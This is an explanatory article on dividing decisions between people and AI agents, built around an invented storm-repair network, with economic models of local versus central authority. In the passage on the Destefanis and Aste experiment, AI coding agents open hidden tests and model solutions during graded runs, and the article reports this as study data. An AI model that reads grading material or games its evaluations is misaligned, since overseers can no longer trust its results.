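# Decentralised decision making in networks of people and AI systems

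## What it means to spread decisions across people and AI systems

In decentralised decision making, several people or machines each decide part of a shared problem without waiting for one coordinator. Organisations have worked this way with people for centuries. Many now let AI systems make some of the decisions too, so they have to reconsider who should decide what, and whom each decider must ask first.

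In an invented example, a storm has brought down power lines across a region. Twelve repair depots have crews on the road, and one control room watches the whole network. Each depot has a human crew chief and an AI dispatch agent. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over several steps towards a goal, usually with software tools. The dispatch agent reads fault reports, plans routes and sends crews their instructions. For the next two days, these people and systems must keep deciding which fault each depot repairs next, when one depot lends a crew to another, and when a repaired line goes live again.

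Suppose the control room makes every decision. A crew chief hears over the radio that a bridge is under water, and that the broken pole in the fault report is only a branch resting on a wire. The control room could ask twelve depots for such news after every repair, but the crews would stand idle meanwhile, and road conditions would have changed by the time they got an answer.

If the depots make every decision, they do well at choosing which fault to repair next. They do badly at lending crews, because a chief who sends a crew away keeps local customers waiting and cannot see whether the neighbouring depot's need is greater. Switching goes even worse, because one depot may finish its repair and turn the line on while a neighbour's crew is handling the wires further along the same circuit.

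Real grids show the same split. The National Academies' *Enhancing the Resilience of the Nation's Electricity System* (2017) says that local conditions are best understood at the site of the damage, while risks to the whole system may be better understood at regional level, so information has to flow both ways. According to FPL's *An inside look at the smart technology that keeps the lights on*, the Florida utility's control-centre operators have authority from the substation transformers to the customer's meter, and their primary objective includes the safety of field crews.

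### The basic terms

A decision point is a place in the network where a person, an AI system or a pair of them chooses between options. The storm network has twenty-five decision points if every chief and every agent chooses separately, and thirteen if each chief and agent decide together.

Decision authority is the recognised right to make a given decision without asking anyone else. *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure* (Jensen and Meckling, 1992) defines a "decision right" as the right to decide on an action and to take it, and adds that power means the decision will take effect. By that test, a chief has little authority if the control room routinely reverses their choices, even if the organisation chart puts them in charge.

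Local information is what people or systems at one decision point know and can pass on only slowly or with difficulty. Jensen and Meckling call it specific knowledge, and they count it as transferred only when the recipient understands it well enough to act on it, not merely when the message arrives. They also point out that nobody knows before a decision which fact will matter, so preventing a bad decision would mean sending everything that might matter, even though it often seems in hindsight that one simple message would have been enough. An organisation can send all that knowledge to whoever has the authority to decide, or it can give the authority to whoever already has the knowledge.

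Coupling is the degree to which the best choice at one decision point depends on choices at others. Two depots whose districts share no circuits or crews can decide the order of their repairs almost independently, but the decision to switch a line on depends on every job along its circuit. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for what a link between AI agents creates, and counts as a link any channel through which one agent affects another, even a file that both can edit. Physical coupling needs no such channel, so two crews on one circuit endanger each other even if their depots never communicate.

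Escalation means passing a decision to someone with more authority or knowledge, as a crew chief does after smelling gas beside a fallen pole. For AI agents, *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) distinguishes escalation from a checkpoint, which is a fixed pause at the same step every time, however good the agent's output. In escalation, the agent itself starts the pause, for instance when its inputs contradict each other or the case lies outside its scope. Escalation therefore depends on how well the agent can recognise its own limits, because an agent that is confident but wrong will not pause.

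### Moving authority, moving work and replacing the decider

People use "decentralised" loosely for several different changes. Decentralising moves authority, distributing work moves tasks, and automating replaces a human decision-maker with a machine. An organisation can make any one of these changes without the others.

If the control room sends each depot a numbered list of faults and the crews work down it, the twelve depots share the work, but the control room decides which faults each crew fixes and in what order. Reid and colleagues describe the same pattern in some commercial coding assistants, where an orchestrating agent starts worker agents and gives them sub-tasks to do in parallel. If the control room replaces its human dispatcher with a single AI agent that draws up the same lists, it automates the decision but keeps it central. If it stops sending lists and lets the crew chiefs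 choose which faults to fix, it decentralises the decision, even though the trucks stay at the same depots and it buys no software.

Grid engineers treat whether to automate a decision and where to make it as separate choices. Electric Energy Online's *Distribution automation for disasters blue sky days* describes software that detects a fault, isolates it and restores supply. The logic can run in the operations centre, in the substations, or in devices along the lines that communicate as peers. A human operator tests and approves the logic before it runs automatically.

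Computer scientists use "decentralised" in a different sense, which can cause confusion. *Leveraging the Learning Curve* (2026) calls a distributed system centralised when it relies on a coordinator that usually does all the data processing, and decentralised when no single component has that job. This definition depends on where processing happens, so a company that spread its processing over twelve depots could count as decentralised even if head office made every decision.

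### Four arrangements

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) sorts teams of AI agents into four types according to which members can exchange messages. These types work equally well for networks that include people.

| Arrangement | Who talks to whom | In the storm | Channels for 12 depots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each member reports to a collector; members never talk to each other | Each depot picks its own faults, and the control room only compiles the reports | 12 |
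| Centralised | A coordinator talks to each member; members never talk to each other | The control room assigns every fault and every crew | 12 |
| Decentralised | Any member can talk to any other; there is no coordinator | Depots settle repairs, loans and switching among themselves | 66 |
| Hybrid | A coordinator talks to each member, and some members also talk to each other | The control room decides switching, and neighbouring depots arrange loans | 12, plus one for each pair of neighbours |

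The last column is calculated from the number of depots, *n*. A coordinator needs *n* channels, while a network in which everyone can reach everyone needs *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Doubling the depots from 12 to 24 therefore doubles the coordinator's channels but raises the peer network's from 66 to 276. Experiments with AI teams have measured the overhead of such traffic.

A diagram of communication channels does not show who has authority. The independent and centralised arrangements both have a hub with twelve spokes, but the hub does different things in each. In the independent teams that Kim and colleagues built, the hub joins the members' outputs together without comparing them. In the centralised teams, it divides up the task and monitors progress, and a separate rule determines whether it may override a member. Kim and colleagues therefore distinguish communication, which is passing messages,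 from coordination, which is steering what everyone does. If a control room only relays messages between depots, the depots still make the decisions.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, uses a slightly different list. Its supervisor pattern is the centralised arrangement. In its swarm pattern, agents work at the same time and hand tasks to each other as needed. Its sequential pattern, where one agent's output becomes the next one's input, describes the order of the work but not who is in charge of it.

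### What an agent can do, and how far it acts alone

An AI agent's action-space is the set of actions it is technically able and permitted to take. Its autonomy is how far it may choose its own steps without human involvement. According to IMDA, the action-space depends on the agent's tools and their permissions, while autonomy depends on its instructions and the part people play. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, makes the same distinction, with tools defining the actions and configuration setting the autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as something a designer can choose separately from the agent's capability. It grades autonomy by whether the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.

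Safin and Balta, who write "agency" for an agent's reach, which includes the information open to it as well as its tools, give an example of each combination:

- Small action-space, low autonomy: the agent summarises a document that a person supplies, and the person carries the summary to the next system. In the storm, it condenses one fault report for the crew chief.
- Large action-space, low autonomy: the agent updates a database record or sends a formal notice, but only when a person triggers that step. In the storm, it operates a remote switch on an operator's command.
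- Small action-space, high autonomy: the agent continuously scans new legislation and posts briefings, with no power to alter an official record. In the storm, it watches the weather and re-ranks the faults unprompted.
- Large action-space, high autonomy: the agent carries a contract filing from start to finish, writing to official records at every step while a person monitors. In the storm, it picks the faults, sends the crews and switches the lines.

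They argue that the two settings constrain each other. The more an agent does alone, the fewer chances a person has to correct it, so its reach should shrink to what the model can handle reliably. They present this as a qualitative sketch and do not claim to have measured the relationship. They also insist that whether an action can be reversed depends on the action itself, not on who approved it. For example, an operator who switches on a power line can switch it off a second later, but that does not undo the harm to someone who was touching it.

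IMDA offers "authority" as another name for action-space. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) instead distinguishes authority, meaning which decisions an agent may make, from autonomy, meaning how independently it makes them in practice. It is useful to keep action-space, authority and autonomy separate. For example, a dispatch agent that works a switch on command has the switch in its action-space, but the operator has the authority to decide when to use it. If only a written instruction prevents the agent from using the switch unasked, the organisation is relying on the agent to follow that instruction.

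### Where the ideas come from

Economists approached decentralisation as a problem of knowledge. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central board could gather what people on the spot know, and Jensen and Meckling applied this argument to firms. In a market, whoever can make better use of a resource can buy the right to decide about it. A firm may let a machine operator run and maintain a machine, but not sell it and keep the money. Managers must therefore assign decision rights themselves and find a way to ensure that people use them well. Computing and AI researchers took a different approach to decentralisation. Trumpler and colleagues describe decades of work on supply chains in which software agents represented separate decision-makers that planned, negotiated and scheduled together.

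In *Sensemaking AI*, Comes (2026) traces the question of how to divide tasks between people and machines to the 1950s, when Fitts proposed a protocol for air traffic control. Later frameworks for supervising automation, including Sheridan's work on submarines, assumed one operator and one machine. Comes argues that complex problems now require large, improvised networks of people and AI, which those frameworks were never meant to cover. Armed forces had long dealt with many people making decisions at once. From that experience they developed mission command, a doctrine in which commanders give subordinates a purpose and let them choose the method.

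A military question also prompted the National Research Council's *Complex Operational Decision Making in Networked Systems of Humans and Machines* (2014). The US Army's National Ground Intelligence Center wanted to know how people and computers could together turn masses of data into reliable and, where necessary, fast decisions. The Council's committee was asked for findings but no recommendations. It soon found that the subject had no natural boundary and that its members, drawn from many disciplines, lacked a common vocabulary. It settled for a preliminary exploration that could guide later research.

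The five findings are modest. The cycle that fighter pilots learn (observe, update beliefs, choose, act) may not be enough for complex decisions, which branch and loop back. Methods for combining text, images and simulation results were limited, which limited the decisions based on them. More information is not enough by itself, particularly when team members have different goals and delays make it hard to tell which action had which effect. Computer aids would "come of age" once people trusted some of them as near-peer teammates, which would require new testing methods. Finally, people and machines have complementary strengths, with people better at setting priorities and handling the unexpected.

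The National Research Council committee left out organisational structures and systems of authority to keep its focus, though it warned that teams which ignore them can fail. One of its hypothetical cases still involves authority. Guards and image-recognition software watch a group of buildings together, and the guards come to trust the software to detect intruders but not to identify them, because it mistakes dogs for people. The committee suggests that the guards might then restrict the software to nondestructive actions. This would base the software's authority on what the guards had seen it do well.

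The committee's example of a machine teammate was a writing aid that searched for citations while the author worked and then formatted them. The committee expected such abilities to look primitive before long, and they now do. Reid and colleagues describe the current kind of agent as a language model that repeatedly plans, acts through its tools and observes the outcome. According to Trumpler and colleagues, earlier software agents mostly ran on hand-written rules and fixed message formats, and struggled with situations their designers had not foreseen. A dispatch agent with a language model can read a crew chief's hurried note about the bridge and change the route.

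Such an agent can make decisions that once needed a person, but it differs from a human colleague. Reid and colleagues point out that agents act faster than people can supervise, that the threat of dismissal does not deter them, and that copies built from one specification share its flaws. Twelve copies of one dispatch agent could therefore misjudge the same kind of fault on the same night, whereas twelve crew chiefs would probably make different mistakes.

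Few organisations had deliberately built such networks by mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found many agents but hardly any explicit connections between them outside coding. Agents working for different people could still encounter each other in shared documents, calendars and codebases, so a network can form without anyone designing it.

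The work therefore begins with listing the decisions and what each depends on. The next step is to assign each one, locally or centrally, to a person, an AI system or both. It makes sense to grant authority only after this, because its limits depend on the decision it covers. The later steps are to coordinate the decisions that stay local, set up supervision that people can keep up with, and watch for signs of failure. In the storm network, the control room would decide who may switch a line on before anyone connects a dispatch agent to the switches.

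## Listing the decisions and what depends on what

An inventory of decisions should start from what people did, because organisation charts and process diagrams list posts and tasks rather than decisions. The control room's operators and the crew chiefs could go through the log of the last storm together and write down each point at which someone chose between options. Each entry should be a question with more than one possible answer, such as "which open fault does this crew go to next?", rather than an activity such as "dispatch".

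For each entry, the organisation then records:

- who holds the information that the choice depends on
- how soon someone must choose
- how often the choice comes up
- which other decisions it depends on
- whether anyone can undo it
- whether anyone can check the result, and when

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) list eleven characteristics of a task that a person or an AI agent might hand over, several of which match the list here. They argue that the easier a result is to check, the less the delegator has to trust whoever produced it. Software can check a formal proof, but open-ended research needs either a trusted worker or expensive oversight. Sending an email outside the company calls for tighter limits than drafting one, because nobody can take back a sent email. Their list describes one task at a time, so it leaves out dependence on other tasks.

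The table shows the completed inventory for the three repair decisions, assuming four crews per depot and an average repair time of three hours.

| | Which fault next? | Lend a crew? | Switch the line on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the information | Crew chief (roads, damage); dispatch agent (fault reports, routes) | Both depots, each knowing its own queue | Every crew on the circuit; control room (state of the network) |
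| How soon | Within minutes, or a crew stands idle | Within an hour or so | Can wait until every crew has reported |
| How often | Every 45 minutes at each depot | A few times a day | After the last repair on each circuit |
| Depends on | Crews available after loans | Repairs under way at both depots; other loans | All work on the circuit; other switches that feed it |
| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, at the cost of a wasted drive | Yes, at the cost of two drives | The switch, yes; an injury, no |
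| Can anyone check the result? | Partly: power returns, but another fault might have been more urgent | Poorly: nobody sees what the crew would have done at home | Yes, within seconds, but too late to protect a crew |

At this rate the twelve depots together make sixteen choices an hour about which fault to work on next. A control room that made all of them would have less than four minutes for each. The last row matters most for switching. A meter shows immediately that a line is live, but the useful check is whether anyone is still working on it, and that has to be done before the line is switched on.

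If two parts of an entry would get different answers in the table, they are separate decisions and need separate entries. For example, "Operate the switch" covers both turning a line on and turning it off, which an operator may need to do instantly when someone is in danger. The organisation can also use the finished inventory to sort decisions by risk.

Teams need to update the inventory as their practice changes. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI, asks each team to keep a "delegation registry" of what it has handed to AI, why, with how much autonomy, and how well the AI has done so far. It treats any unrecorded delegation as a breach of the framework. It argues that organisations under pressure to produce more keep delegating more, so taking a task back should be routine and carry no stigma.

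### Drawing the dependency matrix

The "depends on" row soon becomes hard to read as the inventory grows. A dependency matrix shows the same information in a square grid. According to *Design and Structure Matrix (DSM)*, Don Steward published the first version in 1981 to analyse processes.

The matrix lists the decisions down the side and again, in the same order, across the top. Each row has a mark in every column whose outcome could change the best choice in that row. The guide *Reading a DSM* uses the opposite layout, in which the marks in a column show what that column's decision depends on. Both layouts are common, so the drawing needs a note on how to read it. A matrix should also hold only one kind of relationship, as *different dsm types* points out, or the analysis will make no sense. For instance, a record of which depots share a radio channel belongs in a separate matrix.

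The example below covers two neighbouring depots, A and B, that share a circuit. Either depot can make the circuit live from its own end. A 1 means whoever makes the row decision needs to know the result of the column decision. A 2 means someone has to make the two decisions together.

| Row depends on column | A: next fault | B: next fault | A: lend to B | B: lend to A | A: switch on | B: switch on |
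|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: next fault | – | | 1 | 1 | | |
| B: next fault | | – | 1 | 1 | | |
| A: lend to B | 1 | 1 | – | 2 | | |
| B: lend to A | 1 | 1 | 2 | – | | |
| A: switch on | 1 | 1 | | | – | 2 |
| B: switch on | 1 | 1 | | | 2 | – |

Most people would first list the decisions depot by depot, A's three and then B's three. In that order, every 2 sits three places away from the diagonal, and giving each depot all of its own decisions looks fine. Rearranging the rows and columns in the same order, without changing any marks, brings the 2s next to each other. Engineers use the same technique on products. In an example from *different dsm types*, they sort the parts of a car's climate control system into three clusters, which a manufacturer could order from different suppliers.

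Each block of 2s should have one owner. Here, one person or system should decide all switching on the shared circuit, and one should decide loans between A and B. The two "next fault" decisions have no mark between them, so they can stay with separate crew chiefs. *Reading a DSM* suggests adding columns for details such as each decision's current owner, which would show where two owners now split a block.

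Grouping does not remove the 1s, and in this example six dependencies still cross from one owner to another. Each chief needs to know which crews the loans leave available, the owner of the loans needs to know what each chief's crews are doing, and whoever switches the line on needs to know that both chiefs' crews are off it.

With all twelve depots, the three decisions become 36, and the matrix has 1,260 cells to consider. Few need an interview, because a circuit map supplies most of the switching marks and a list of neighbouring depots supplies most of the loan marks.

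### Interfaces that nobody owns

Each remaining dependency is an interface between two owners, and someone has to be responsible for it. *When Agents Coordinate* (Destefanis and Aste, 2026) records what happens when nobody is. In 1,902 runs, AI coding agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote small Python programs. They worked mostly in teams of two to eight, with a few teams of sixteen and some agents working alone for comparison. Destefanis and Aste logged the agents' messages and file use, and used a fixed set of tests to pass or fail each program.

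The agents worked on two kinds of task. In the first, the team had to piece together a specification that had been split into four parts and distributed among its members. In the second, different agents owned the steps in a chain and had to agree on what each step would pass to the next. The agents could message anyone, and their contacts followed the dependencies in the work. In teams of eight, the average agent had repeated contact with about 5.5 of its seven teammates on the shared specification, but only about three on the chain.

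One of the chains had eight steps for producing invoices. Teams of two and four agents succeeded in nine runs out of ten. Teams of eight, in which each agent had one step, failed all ten. Every failure occurred between the seventh step, which calculated tax, and the eighth, which formatted the invoices. The specification required the seventh step to pass on its figure unrounded and the eighth to round everything once at the end. One agent had both instructions in the smaller teams, while in the teams of eight they were split between two agents.

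The larger teams discussed rounding in all ten runs and sent more messages than the teams of four, but they never agreed on how to do it. Each agent's step was correct and the finished program ran, so neither agent had any sign of a fault. Destefanis and Aste conclude that every interface needs an owner, but they did not test this by assigning one, and the smaller teams differed in size as well as in who owned the two steps. Still, ten identical failures at one boundary are unlikely to be due to chance.

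*Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (Wang and Liu, 2026) describes how such a mismatch can arise even without conflicting instructions. A company adds the status "expired" to its order system. One agent changes the server and another changes the customers' software, but they work from different definitions of the status. Each change is correct under its own definition, but together they cause an error. In the storm, the word "clear" might cause the same problem. A crew chief may mean that everyone is down from the pole, while the control room takes it to mean that the crew has also removed its earthing clamps. Whoever owns that interface must have the authority to set one meaning and make both sides use it.

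### What each side must observe, predict and direct

An owner can settle what "clear" means, but the parties must also be able to work with each other from minute to minute. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, developed interdependence analysis for this purpose, originally for people working with robots. They separate hard dependencies, where one party cannot do the job without the other, from soft ones, where help only makes the work faster or more reliable. A colleague's remark that it has started to rain serves a soft dependency. For either kind, the design has to provide three things:

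- Observability: each party can see the relevant parts of the other's status, and what the other knows about the task and the surroundings.
- Predictability: each party acts consistently enough for the other to plan around it.
- Directability: each party can influence what the other does, whether by an order, a suggestion or a warning.

The analysis is a table in which the designer breaks the task into steps and lists the knowledge, senses and skills that each step requires. For each possible division of roles, the table has one column for whoever performs the step and one for each possible helper. In the performer's column, green means able to do the step reliably, yellow means not always reliable, orange means having some of the ability, and red means unable to do it. In a helper's column, green means help that saves effort, yellow means help that improves reliability, orange means help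 the performer cannot do without, and red means no help is possible.

In one example, a robot can steer around obstacles but sometimes misjudges whether it could drive over one. A person can help, so both cells are yellow. This pairing requires that the person can see the obstacle, that the robot reliably stops and asks when it is unsure, and that the person's answer changes where the robot goes.

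The dispatch agent has the same weakness with flooded roads, so the crew chief needs to see the planned route before the crew leaves, to know when the agent will ask about a doubtful road, and to be able to close a road on the agent's map. The agent needs to get the chief's radio news in a form it can read, to know when the chief intends to depart from the plan, and to be able to warn the chief about a fault the chief has not seen.

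Johnson and colleagues used the method in a simulated disaster-response contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In one task, an operator and a humanoid robot had to pick up a hose. The team first automated the grasp by recording a successful attempt and replaying it. This failed repeatedly, because the robot could not check its grip and the replay gave the operator no chance to. The team then let the operator preview, change, repeat or skip each step. In the contest, 8 of the 50 recorded sequences still failed, but the team recovered each time. Controlling the arm joint by joint accounted for only 1% of arm commands, but three of the five runs would have failed without it.

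The team came first among 26, with 52 points to the runner-up's 39. The contest compared whole robot systems and their operators, so it cannot show how much the method contributed. The method's designers warn against providing as much visibility as possible, since too much information can be as harmful as too little.

### Decisions that no chart shows

The person named in the inventory may not be the one who decides. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide, and real authority as effective control over the decision. In its economic model, a subordinate investigates the options and proposes one, which a superior may overrule. A superior who knows little about the options does best to approve the proposal, because overruling it could mean picking something worse. The subordinate then has real authority, even though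 the superior still has the right to decide.

Let *E* be the probability that the superior learns enough to judge the options, and *e* the probability that the subordinate does. The superior has real authority with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. If an operator knows enough to judge 20% of proposals and the dispatch agent 90%, the agent effectively makes 72% of the decisions and the operator 20%. In the remaining 8%, neither knows enough to choose.

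In the model, superiors also check less as their subordinates improve, because they gain less from checking. Let *B* be the value to the superior of the option she would choose herself, and *α* the average share of that value she gets from the subordinate's favourite. The gain from a little more checking is proportional to (1 − *αe*)*B*. With *e* at 0.9, raising *α* from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts that gain from 0.55*B* to 0.19*B*. Real authority therefore moves to a capable and well-aligned subordinate even when no one is lazy. Aghion and Tirole find that overload and urgency, both of which occur in a storm, have the same effect.

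They see this as a benefit because a subordinate who expects to get their way will put more effort into finding good options. That may well be true of crew chiefs, but it is doubtful for a dispatch agent, which has no obvious reason to search less carefully because an operator might overrule it. The part of the model about information does apply to AI systems. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies it to systems that propose a menu of options and frame the trade-offs, and concludes that such a system can gain real authority even if managers keep the final sign-off.

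Suppose a depot has forty open faults, and the dispatch agent shows the chief three of them, with one highlighted. The chief approves one, and the log records a human decision. But the agent has already ruled out the other 37, perhaps including the one the chief would have chosen after hearing about the bridge. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) describes the same pattern in recruiters' shortlists and ranked lists of suppliers. It advises companies to record what the system ranked, filtered, summarised or set as the default, as well as who approved the outcome.

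The problem can exist even when results are good. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports an online experiment with 290 people that compared an AI that recommended an answer with one designed to help people weigh hypotheses. Both groups performed equally well, but those who received recommendations required less evidence before deciding and made a different mix of errors. This effect is separate from the better-known automation bias, and experts were just as susceptible to it as novices. An organisation that counted only correct decisions would have missed it.

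*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) offers a test of whether approval is meaningful. The approver must be able to inspect the evidence and any objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation or escalate it. The chief with three faults on the screen fails the first part, and giving the chief the full list would easily fix this.

To find out who holds real authority, Aghion and Tirole suggest using questionnaires, looking at whom past decisions benefited, and noticing whose favour people in the organisation seek. They also suggest counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, but caution that subordinates may not propose things they expect to be rejected. With an AI system, a low count could mean that its rankings are good or that nobody examines them. The control room could find out which by occasionally asking chiefs to choose before they see the ranking.

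The permissions in a computer system are an equally unreliable guide. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a company that sets up an AI agent to pre-approve discounts, using the roles recorded in the company's software. The agent correctly blocks a new regional director, but it cannot recognise the person everyone relies on for these decisions, because that person has no formal authority in the system. Wang and Liu note that even a chart of who is responsible, accountable or consulted may not show who can overrule whom. The inventory therefore also needs to record, for each decision, who or what narrows the options and who can overrule the choice.

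Organisations can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that a title brings authority. In some of their teams, Destefanis and Aste named one agent as coordinator, but only in that agent's own prompt. Messages did not start to flow through the coordinator. With or without one, almost no channel in the teams of eight carried a disproportionate share of the traffic (none of 1,170 on the shared specification and 2 of 1,077 on the chain).

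At first the coordinator title seemed to do harm. In one condition, two agents in a team of eight held contradictory rules and the team could not coordinate through shared files. Teams without a coordinator passed all 20 of their runs, while teams with one passed 6 of 10. The researchers then discovered that agents could reach the grading material and, across the study, had opened the hidden tests in 234 runs and the model solution in 77. In 244 more runs with decoys in place of those files, the difference vanished, with 20 passes in 30 runs without a coordinator and 21 in 32 with one. The coordinator made no reliable difference under the other file rules either. The new runs covered only the shared specification, so the only evidence for the rounding failure still comes from the original ten runs.

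These experiments tested only a title. The other agents' prompts did not mention the coordinator, and nothing made the agents send their messages through it. A depot that the control room names as "lead" for crew loans would also have little more than a title, unless neighbouring chiefs have to bring their requests to it and it can turn them down.

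## Choosing between local and central decisions

The inventory often supports both local and central decisions. For crew loans, the depots have a reason to decide because each knows its own queue best. But the best loan also depends on what the other depots are doing, which favours leaving the decision to the control room. The organisation has to compare the mistakes the control room would make because it knows less about each queue with the mistakes the depots would make because they aren't coordinated.

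The classic case for local decisions is Hayek's 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society". He was replying to Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, who held that a planning board with enough information could run an economy by setting prices and production targets. Hayek argued that a central board cannot have "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which lorry is about to make a half-empty journey (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025, *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*). He wrote that such knowledge "cannot enter into statistics" (quoted in Khaleej Times). He concluded that decisions should stay with the people who have the knowledge, and he relied on market prices to tell them what everyone else needed.

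The crew chief's news about the flooded bridge is knowledge of this kind, so Hayek's argument gives the control room a reason to let the depots decide. But the depots do not buy crews from each other at market prices, so the argument does not show how much coordination the control room would lose by doing this.

Team theory, which Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner set out in 1972, puts both sides into one calculation. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, call it economists' first attempt to understand decisions inside firms. A team here is a group of people who share one aim but know different things, and for whom passing on or processing what they know takes time, effort or money. If communication were free and instant, every member would know everything. They would all choose the same plan, because they want the same result, and it would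 not matter who held authority. Authority therefore matters within a team only because messages take time, cost money or lose detail.

### A model with two depots

Suppose depots A and B must each choose when to work on a circuit they share. The control room has pencilled in one time for both, but roads and weather make a different time best for each. A would do best to start *t*₁ hours after the planned time and B *t*₂ hours after it, with negative numbers meaning earlier. Both numbers average zero, both have variance *V*, and neither helps to predict the other. The depots actually start at *d*₁ and *d*₂. The further apart they start, the longer customers on the circuit go without power. The total loss is:

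(*d*₁ − *t*₁)² + (*d*₂ − *t*₂)² + 2*k*(*d*₁ − *d*₂)²

The first two terms penalise working at a locally bad time. The third penalises working at different times, and *k* measures the coupling.

In the first case, each depot decides alone, without communicating, and tries to keep the total loss low. A knows *t*₁, but its best guess for *d*₂ is zero, because B is as likely to start early as late. The expected loss is lowest where (*d*₁ − *t*₁) + 2*kd*₁ = 0, so A chooses *d*₁ = *t*₁/(1 + 2*k*), and B follows the same rule. Each depot moves only part of the way towards its own best time, because moving further would risk a larger mismatch. On average, bad local timing adds 8*k*²*V*/(1 + 2*k*)² to the loss and the mismatch adds 4*kV*/(1 + 2*k*)², for a total of 4*kV*/(1 + 2*k*).

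A centre that knows both *t*₁ and *t*₂ could instead choose both starting times. It does best to keep their average equal to the average of *t*₁ and *t*₂, and to narrow the gap between the starting times to (*t*₁ − *t*₂)/(1 + 4*k*). Its expected loss is 4*kV*/(1 + 4*k*), which is always lower than the depots' loss.

For example, let *k* be 1, with A's best time two hours late and B's one hour early. If each decides alone, A starts 40 minutes late and B 20 minutes early, for a loss of 4.2. The centre has A start 48 minutes late and B 12 minutes late, for a loss of 3.6. It starts B late, although B would prefer to start early, because it knows how late A needs to be, which B could not have worked out alone.

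A real centre knows less than this. Let *q* be the share of the local variance that its reports capture. It can coordinate perfectly on the part it knows, but it cannot respond at all to the rest, so its expected loss is:

*q* × 4*kV*/(1 + 4*k*) + 2(1 − *q*)*V*

This is lower than the depots' loss only if *q* is greater than (1 + 4*k*)/(1 + 2*k*)².

| Coupling (*k*) | Loss if the depots decide alone | Loss with a fully informed centre | Share the centre must know to do better | Delay that cancels a perfect report's advantage |
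|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33*V* | 0.29*V* | 97% | 1.3 minutes |
| 1 | 1.33*V* | 0.80*V* | 56% | 28 minutes |
| 10 | 1.90*V* | 0.98*V* | 9% | 113 minutes |

With weak coupling, even a perfectly informed centre would lose only 14% less than depots deciding alone, and a centre that knew 80% of local conditions would lose nearly twice as much as they do, 0.63*V*. With strong coupling, depots deciding alone stay so close to the planned time that they lose almost 2*V*, the loss under a centre that knew nothing about local conditions and held both depots to the plan. A centre therefore needs little local knowledge to do better than the depots.

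### When reports arrive late

The last column of the table accounts for delay. Suppose the best starting times drift, so that conditions ten minutes apart have a correlation of 0.9, conditions twenty minutes apart 0.81, and so on. An old report explains a share of the current variance equal to the square of that correlation, so a report that was perfect when sent gives the centre a *q* of 0.81 after ten minutes and 0.66 after twenty. The centre loses its advantage when *q* falls to the break-even share.

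The centre's time limit runs from when someone observes the conditions to when the crew receives its instruction, so it includes any time the decision waits for approval. Imperfect reports shorten the limit. If they capture only 80% of local conditions to begin with, the limit at *k* = 1 falls from 28 minutes to 17.

For the choice of the next fault, a decision with weak coupling, the control room would have to receive the information, decide and reply in little more than a minute. It has more time for crew loans, because a loan affects two depots' plans and depends less on local conditions. These time limits depend on the assumed correlation, and all three halve if conditions change twice as fast.

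An organisation can rarely measure *k* exactly, but it can estimate the two losses. Crew chiefs could review the last storm's log and mark which decisions went wrong because the person deciding lacked a local fact, and which went wrong because two depots' choices clashed. To estimate *q*, they could ask control room staff to guess each depot's best choice from the control room's screens, then compare those guesses with what the chiefs on the spot would have chosen.

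### What the model leaves out

The depots in the model do not communicate with each other. If each sent the other the reports it would have sent to the centre, each could work out what the centre would have ordered and adjust it using information that only it has. Their expected loss would fall to *q* × 4*kV*/(1 + 4*k*) + (1 − *q*) × 4*kV*/(1 + 2*k*), which is lower than the centre's whenever *q* is below 100%.

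Within a team, a centre with no better information cannot beat peers who share what they know. It needs some other advantage, such as fewer channels to maintain or better analysis of the same reports. The peers' advantage is small when coupling is strong. At *k* = 10 it is less than a tenth of *V*, and it disappears if the depots apply different rules to the same reports, a problem similar to that of the AI agents that never agreed on how to round invoices.

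The model also assumes that each depot knows its own conditions perfectly. If a depot knows only a share *p* of them, the centre's break-even share falls in proportion, to *p*(1 + 4*k*)/(1 + 2*k*)². When the depots know 80% and *k* is 1, central decisions do better if the centre knows more than 44%. The choice therefore depends on how much the centre knows compared with the depots, and control room staff may know things about a depot's district that the depot's chief does not, such as the load on a transformer.

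Conditions at the two depots are independent in the model, but one storm hits them both. If A's roads are flooded, B's probably are too, so each depot can partly guess what the other will do. This lowers the loss under either arrangement, and the break-even formula no longer holds exactly. The smooth drift is also a simplification, because a flooded bridge makes even a recent report worthless at once.

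The squared terms matter most for switching. They give small errors little weight and let a good result in one place offset a bad one elsewhere. But turning on a line while someone is still working on it is a serious error even if the timing is only slightly off, and good results elsewhere don't make up for it. The table would also allow the owner of a tightly coupled decision to act on a report more than an hour old, which nobody should rely on when switching on a line.

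### When the depots want different things

Crew chiefs answer to their own customers, so they may not act as a team. Suppose each chief counts only half the loss from a mismatch, because the other half falls on the neighbouring depot. Each then chooses *d* = *t*/(1 + *k*), which is closer to their own best time. At *k* = 1, the joint loss rises from 1.33*V* to 1.5*V*, and the share the centre must know falls from 56% to 42%. At *k* = 10, that share falls from 9% to 2%.

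These figures seem to favour central decisions when interests compete, but they assume that the chiefs report honestly. If the control room always settles on a compromise, a chief who wants to start two hours late has a reason to ask to start four hours late.

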